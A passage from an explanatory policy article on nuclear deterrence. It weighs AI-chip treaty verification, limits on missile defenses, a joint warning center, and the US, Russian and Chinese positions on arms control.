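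Deciding what the processor should forbid would be harder. A treaty could name technologies known to threaten a nuclear deterrent, such as advanced missile defense. But AI might also discover a threat nobody had foreseen, and watching for that would mean monitoring a country's entire research system. Aarne and Petrie suggest this may be more feasible than it sounds if AI on these chips eventually does most of the research, though they expect it to be intrusive and very difficult.

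Narrow missile defense software would be especially easy to miss. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a chip would have difficulty detecting even whether it was controlling a drone, let alone what the drone was for. A program that sorts warheads from decoys may look much like one that sorts other sensor readings. Engineers could also train the program on a few chips, and Aarne and Petrie expect small amounts of unregistered computing power to remain available under any such system.

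A weaker country might reject a sovereignty guarantee even if the chips worked. By the time AI produced an unforeseen weapon, that country could be too far behind to bargain. It would do better to demand a rough balance of AI power early on, through a cap on computing or access to the leading models. The leading country would prefer to promise not to threaten anyone's deterrent, since it could then keep its lead.

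### What governments could use now

Limits on defenses are the most practical remedy, because the superpowers accepted them for 30 years and satellites can still count silos and orbiting interceptors. A joint warning center comes next, because the United States and Russia have already negotiated one and neither would have to give up a weapon to open it. The rest of Mutual Defense Emphasis depends on cuts that none of the three powers has agreed to. No country has gone beyond offering to share a working shield. A country could promise restraint tomorrow, but rivals would have little reason to believe it unless something penalized or prevented a breach. Active shields and trusted AI chips rank last because nobody has built either for this purpose.

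Governments have shown little interest in limiting missile defenses again. Russia has repeatedly asked for talks, but Baklitskiy and colleagues wrote in 2021 that Washington had shown no interest in negotiating. American officials used to say that they relied on deterrence rather than defense against Russia and China. Trump's 2025 order for a shield against both countries makes that assurance hard to repeat.

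China's position is more ambiguous. Zhao and Stefanovich (2023), in *Missile Defense and the Strategic Relationship*, found no sign that Beijing had completely ruled out cooperative measures, but China was developing its own missile defenses and wanted to keep its options open. Zhao and Stefanovich suggest a trade in which China would cap its nuclear stockpile and the United States would limit its strategic forces, including missile defenses. Since their research ended in October 2022, China's arsenal has grown and the United States has begun Golden Dome, so each side would now have to give up more.

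A joint warning center would fit the dialogue on nuclear risks that the three presidents promised in November 2026. Their governments could discuss the center without first agreeing on how many interceptors each may have.
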